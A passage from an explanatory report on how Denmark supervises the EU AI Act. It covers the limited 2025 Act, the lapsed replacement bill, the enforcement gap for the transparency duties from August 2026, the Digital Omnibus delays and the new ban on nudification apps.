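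The full guide, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der udleder følelser på arbejdspladser og uddannelsesinstitutioner*, quotes the AI Act, which defines biometric data as personal data produced by specific technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Under this definition, the call centre would breach (f) if its software judged an employee's mood from the sound of their voice. If the software judged mood only from the words in transcripts, (f) would probably not apply.

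### The first inspections

Digitaliseringsstyrelsen had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices by September 2026, as it announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). Telemarketing was among the sectors it inspected.

The agency supervises only (a), (b), (c), (e) and (f), so the inspections must have concerned at least one of these. In telemarketing, (f) is an obvious candidate because call centres already record their employees' voices, but (a) and (b), on manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, could also be relevant to phone sales. The Danish word for inspection, *tilsyn*, covers checks by letter as well as visits, so the announcement is not evidence that officials have used their power to enter premises without a court order.

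FH had asked in the consultation for early checks on emotion recognition at work. The announcement came about thirteen months after the agency received its powers. That is not especially early, but the agency also had to write its guidance in that time.

There is no sign so far that the Data Protection Agency or the Court Administration has brought a case under Article 5. The Data Protection Agency has worked on AI under its older powers. In Datatilsynet's *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026), published on 1 December, it announced closer attention to companies and public authorities that unintentionally process personal data in publicly available AI tools, after receiving many reports of data breaches. The 2025 Act adds nothing to this data protection work.

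Computerworld's *Disse offentlige myndigheders brug af AI er kommet under lup* (November 2026) describes a review of two Danish public authorities' use of AI, in which they had to answer questions about data protection and employees' rights. Both subjects fall largely under other laws, so the review does not by itself show that anyone has used the 2025 Act against a public authority.

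## The rules the 2025 Act does not cover, and the lapsed bill to replace it

The 2025 Act sets up supervision only for prohibitions (a) to (g) in Article 5 of the AI Act. This leaves out most of the AI Act's rules. Those rules still bind companies and public bodies in Denmark, but in early October 2026 no Danish authority could act against those who ignored them.

The table gives the dates as they stand after the Digital Omnibus, an EU amendment to the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026.

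| Part of the AI Act | Applies from | Danish supervisor, early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions (a) to (g) | 2 February 2025 | The three authorities in the 2025 Act |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | 2 August 2026, with watermarking postponed to December 2026 | None |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | 2 December 2026 | None |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | None |
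| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 | None |

The rules on general-purpose models are not in the table because the European Commission enforces them itself.

The transparency duties were the first of the parts without a supervisor to apply. Companies that supply chatbots must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Suppliers of AI that generates text, images, sound or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated (known as watermarking). Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake (a realistic fake image or recording) must disclose that it is artificial. Employers and businesses that use emotion recognition lawfully must tell the people exposed to it.

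A call centre, for example, may use software that judges its customers' moods, as long as it tells them. The Agency for Digital Government has no power to check whether the call centre tells them, and a Danish court cannot fine the call centre if it doesn't. Article 99 of the EU AI Act, however, allows fines of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the transparency duties.

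### The replacement bill

On 16 September 2025, about six weeks after the 2025 Act took effect, the minister for digital affairs, Caroline Stage, sent Parliament's digital committee a draft bill that would repeal it and cover the whole AI Act in one statute (Stage, 2025, *Orientering om høring over udkast til lovforslag*). The draft kept the existing rules on prohibited practices and added rules on high-risk systems and transparency. It also dealt with the choice of authorities, their powers and the penalties.

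The new law was to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Høring over udkast til forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser* (2025), the letter that opened the consultation.

The draft did not settle who would supervise the high-risk uses in Annex III. KL, the association of Danish municipalities, complained in its response, *Høringssvar om forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser* (2025), that the draft left open both which authorities would be responsible and how many there would be. KL gave education, employment and access to public benefits as examples of these uses, which are the ones most likely to affect ordinary people. The ministry had already put off the same question in 2024.

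The AI Act itself partly determines who supervises AI systems. Under Article 74, the authority that supervises a bank normally also supervises the high-risk AI the bank uses in its financial services, which in Denmark would be Finanstilsynet. The authorities that already check machinery, lifts or toys normally also check the AI built into them. For police, border control and the courts, the independence rule in Article 74(8) limits which authorities can be chosen. But the Act does not determine who should check a municipality's software for assessing benefit claims, or a company's software for sorting job applications.

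On powers and penalties, the draft went further than the 2025 Act. The response of Danske Regioner (2025) discusses several of its provisions:

- Authorities could use a hidden identity.
- They could order the owner of a website or other online interface to change or remove content that breached the AI Act, or to add a warning.
- Section 17 dealt, among other things, with wrongly classifying a system as not high-risk in order to escape the requirements.

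The powers to use a hidden identity and to issue orders about online content probably come from the EU's market surveillance regulation, which lists both among the minimum powers of product authorities. An authority may, for example, need to buy a product without revealing who it is. The last item matters because the AI Act lets a provider conclude that its own system poses no significant risk and is exempt from the strict requirements, even if the system is used in an area listed in Annex III. Without a penalty for abusing this exception, a provider would have little to lose by claiming it wrongly.

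### What municipalities and regions objected to

KL feared that several market surveillance authorities would cause confusion and inconsistent practice. It wanted the Agency for Digital Government to supervise everything the municipalities do under the AI Act. Municipalities were already so unsure about the legal framework that several AI projects had slowed down, and KL thought a single supervisor would interpret the rules consistently and give more practical advice.

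The Data Ethics Council had preferred the Data Protection Agency for this role. KL's choice is understandable, since its members would be the ones supervised. It asked for guidance on how to succeed with the technology within the law, rather than on what is forbidden, and it hoped for a "proactive and advisory" supervisor. KL also expected closer interplay between AI rules and data protection rules if the Agency for Digital Government had the task. That argument is weak, because the Data Protection Agency would still supervise data protection, and municipalities would have to deal with two authorities whenever the AI used personal data.

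Danske Regioner, whose members run the public hospitals, supported the draft in principle but criticised much of the detail. Its main concern was legal safeguards. Some companies will accept a fixed-penalty notice to end a case quickly, while others will want a court hearing. If the authority treats accepted notices as precedents, it may judge the second group by a standard that no court has tested. The ministry had promised under the 2025 Act that there would be no such notices until the case law was clear. Keeping that condition in the new law would meet most of the objection.

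The regions also asked for clearer limits on hidden identities and on checks without a court order, and for a way to claim compensation. Under the draft, a company that lost income or suffered bad publicity because of a mistaken investigation would have to bear the loss itself.

Danske Regioner also asked more practical questions about online content. It wanted to know how far back along a chain of links a provider's responsibility goes, and whether a Danish authority could forbid Telegram or Facebook to show material posted by someone outside the EU. It found no answer in the draft. It also thought the draft too national in outlook, since Danish hospitals and authorities will mostly use AI developed abroad, and said the draft did not describe how Danish inspectors would get access to foreign code. This second complaint is less serious, because EU law already obliges market surveillance authorities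 to help each other across borders, and a Danish statute does not need to repeat that duty.

The regions asked what would happen to a public authority that wrongly but in good faith judged its system not to be high-risk. Danske Regioner described the provision as covering misclassification intended to get round the rules, so an honest mistake should fall outside it. But the regions were right that the draft should explain how an authority would prove intent.

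Both associations wanted funding. KL listed what the AI Act would require of municipalities, including staff training, documentation, human oversight, system registration and assessments of how high-risk AI affects fundamental rights. Danske Regioner asked for negotiations under the Danish rule that the state compensates regions and municipalities for the cost of new legislation. Most of these costs come from the AI Act, not the Danish bill, so delaying the bill does not remove them.

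### The election

The legislative programme for 2025–26, which Folketinget published, scheduled the bill for the second half of February 2026. The bill was still on schedule on 3 February, when the Prime Minister's Office (Statsministeriet) updated its *Status for lovforslag mv. 2025/26* (2026). The government introduced it some time between that update and the general election in March.

Under the Danish constitution, every bill that Parliament has not finally adopted lapses at an election. Parliament took ten weeks to pass the 2025 Act, and at that pace a bill introduced in late February would have become law in May, well before August. But an election had to take place by the end of October 2026, and the prime minister can call one at any time, so a bill introduced that late in the term ran some risk of lapsing.

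Denmark then took longer than ever before to form a new government, which was in place only in early June, as B.T.'s *Regering fremsætter prioriterede lovforslag inden sommer* (2026) reported. The government planned to introduce two urgent bills, on tax relief for commuters and on property valuations, and then a group of priority bills on 25 June for Parliament to handle in August. The AI bill could have been in that group, which would have shortened the gap from months to weeks. The government evidently left it out, since by August the ministry was referring to the next parliamentary year.

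### August 2026

The transparency duties began to apply on Sunday 2 August. Four days later, B.T. published *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a report by the news agency Ritzau on the missing supervision. The Ministry of Research, Education and Digital Affairs told Ritzau that work on appointing the authorities was under way and that it expected to reintroduce the bill "as soon as possible" in the coming parliamentary year.

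Denmark had supervisors for the prohibitions from August 2025, but none for the rules that had just begun to apply. The article makes this clear further down, but the summary above it states too broadly that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor.

Johan Busse, who chairs the Data Ethics Council, told Ritzau that the rules were not symbolic and that companies and authorities had to follow them now. He added that a citizen who discovered an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. Article 85 of the AI Act supports his point about complaints. It gives anyone the right to complain about a breach to the relevant market surveillance authority, but Denmark had no such authority for labelling. The Agency for Digital Government, as the single point of contact, could receive a letter about the deepfake but could not order anyone to label it.

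The labelling duty covers only professional use, which limits Busse's example. It would apply to a company's advertisement or a public authority's video, but not to a fake that a private person makes for amusement. Victims of such fakes need other laws. The Data Protection Agency may be able to help in some cases where the fake shows a real person, and the government's list of February 2026 included a copyright bill to protect people against digitally generated imitations. The bill was due in early March, the month of the election.

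Andreas Holbak Espersen, a director at the business association Dansk Industri, said it was "of course not good enough" that the authorities were not ready. He argued that companies cannot postpone their own compliance until the coming parliamentary year, so they should be able to expect an authority that administers the rules and advises on them.

Companies benefit from the delay. A court cannot punish conduct that no statute made punishable at the time, so a company will probably never face a Danish fine under the AI Act for leaving its chatbot or deepfakes unlabelled before a new law takes effect. A future supervisor could only order it to comply from then on. This is unfair to companies that paid to comply from the first day. It gives Espersen's members a better reason to complain than the lack of advice does, since the agency could publish guidance on transparency without a new statute.

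The AI Act set the end date of the 2025 gap, which the trade union confederation FH had objected to, but the gap that opened in August 2026 lasts until Parliament passes a law.

### How the Digital Omnibus eased the pressure

The gap would have been far more serious if the Digital Omnibus had not delayed the duties for high-risk AI in recruitment, education and public services. They too would have applied from 2 August 2026 without a Danish supervisor.

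The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, about a month after the Danish consultation closed. Parliament and Council reached a deal in May 2026 and planned to adopt it before the August deadline, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives 8 July as the date of adoption and 27 July as the date the amendment took effect, six days before the old deadline.

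Dansk Industri's *AI-omnibus* gives the new dates for the high-risk AI requirements: December 2027 for areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, policing and border control, and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU rules, such as machinery, lifts and toys. The stated reason for the change was to have technical standards and guidance ready first. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), from the Danish standards body Dansk Standard, also says that companies will get more time.

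The postponement was unrelated to Denmark's missing law, but it gave the government sixteen more months to decide who should supervise employers and municipalities, a question its own draft had left open. The government can't use all of that time to decide, because a new supervisor has to hire staff and write guidance, and companies will want to know well before December 2027 who will supervise them.

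The Omnibus is also relevant to KL's worry about having several supervisors. In the recitals of the final text, the Council of the EU (2026) and the European Parliament stress that supervision under different laws should not lead to overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or diverging enforcement. The recitals do not oblige Denmark to choose a single authority, but they make it harder to rely on goodwill for coordination, as the ministry did in 2025.

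### The ban on nudification apps

The Omnibus gave companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk AI, but it also added to the list of prohibited practices. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act bans "nudification" apps, which use AI to turn ordinary pictures of people into fake nude or sexual images without their consent. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

The ban on nudification apps is a new prohibition, separate from the eight that the EU adopted in 2024. The 2025 Act does not cover later additions because it lists the prohibitions by letter instead of referring to Article 5 in general. The Commission had not yet proposed the Omnibus when Parliament chose those letters in May 2025. The Agency for Digital Government therefore has no remit over nudification apps, and section 10 provides no fine for supplying one. A prosecutor could not easily apply the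 section to them either, because Danish criminal law requires a statutory basis for any punishment.

The ban most likely began to apply in Denmark without a supervisor or a penalty. The new parliamentary year opened on 6 October, eight weeks before the ban took effect, and the 2025 Act had taken ten weeks from introduction to adoption. Parliament can pass a short amendment faster, but the ministry had announced a full replacement of the law.

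Danish criminal law already punishes people who spread child sexual abuse material or share intimate pictures without consent. Those provisions apply to the person who misuses an app, while the AI Act's ban is also meant to cover the company that offers it. Denmark was not equipped to enforce the ban against those companies.

### The bill's return

The coalition government of the Social Democrats, the Socialist People's Party, the Moderates and the Social Liberals presented its first legislative programme at the opening of the parliamentary year. Computerworld's *Ny bølge af it-love på vej i Danmark* (2026), published on 6 October, predicted a busy year for digital regulation and cybersecurity, with several bills due in October and others over the winter. It is unclear whether the government has since introduced the AI bill.

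A separate draft law, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Forslag til lov om offentlige myndigheders og organers udvikling og anvendelse* (2026), concerns public bodies' use of personal data in AI, not supervision of the AI Act. It was in consultation until 12 October.

The government cannot reuse the draft of September 2025 unchanged. Its planned starting date has passed, and it predates both the new high-risk deadlines and the ban on nudification apps. If the new bill again lists the prohibitions by letter, Parliament will have to amend the law each time the EU adds one.
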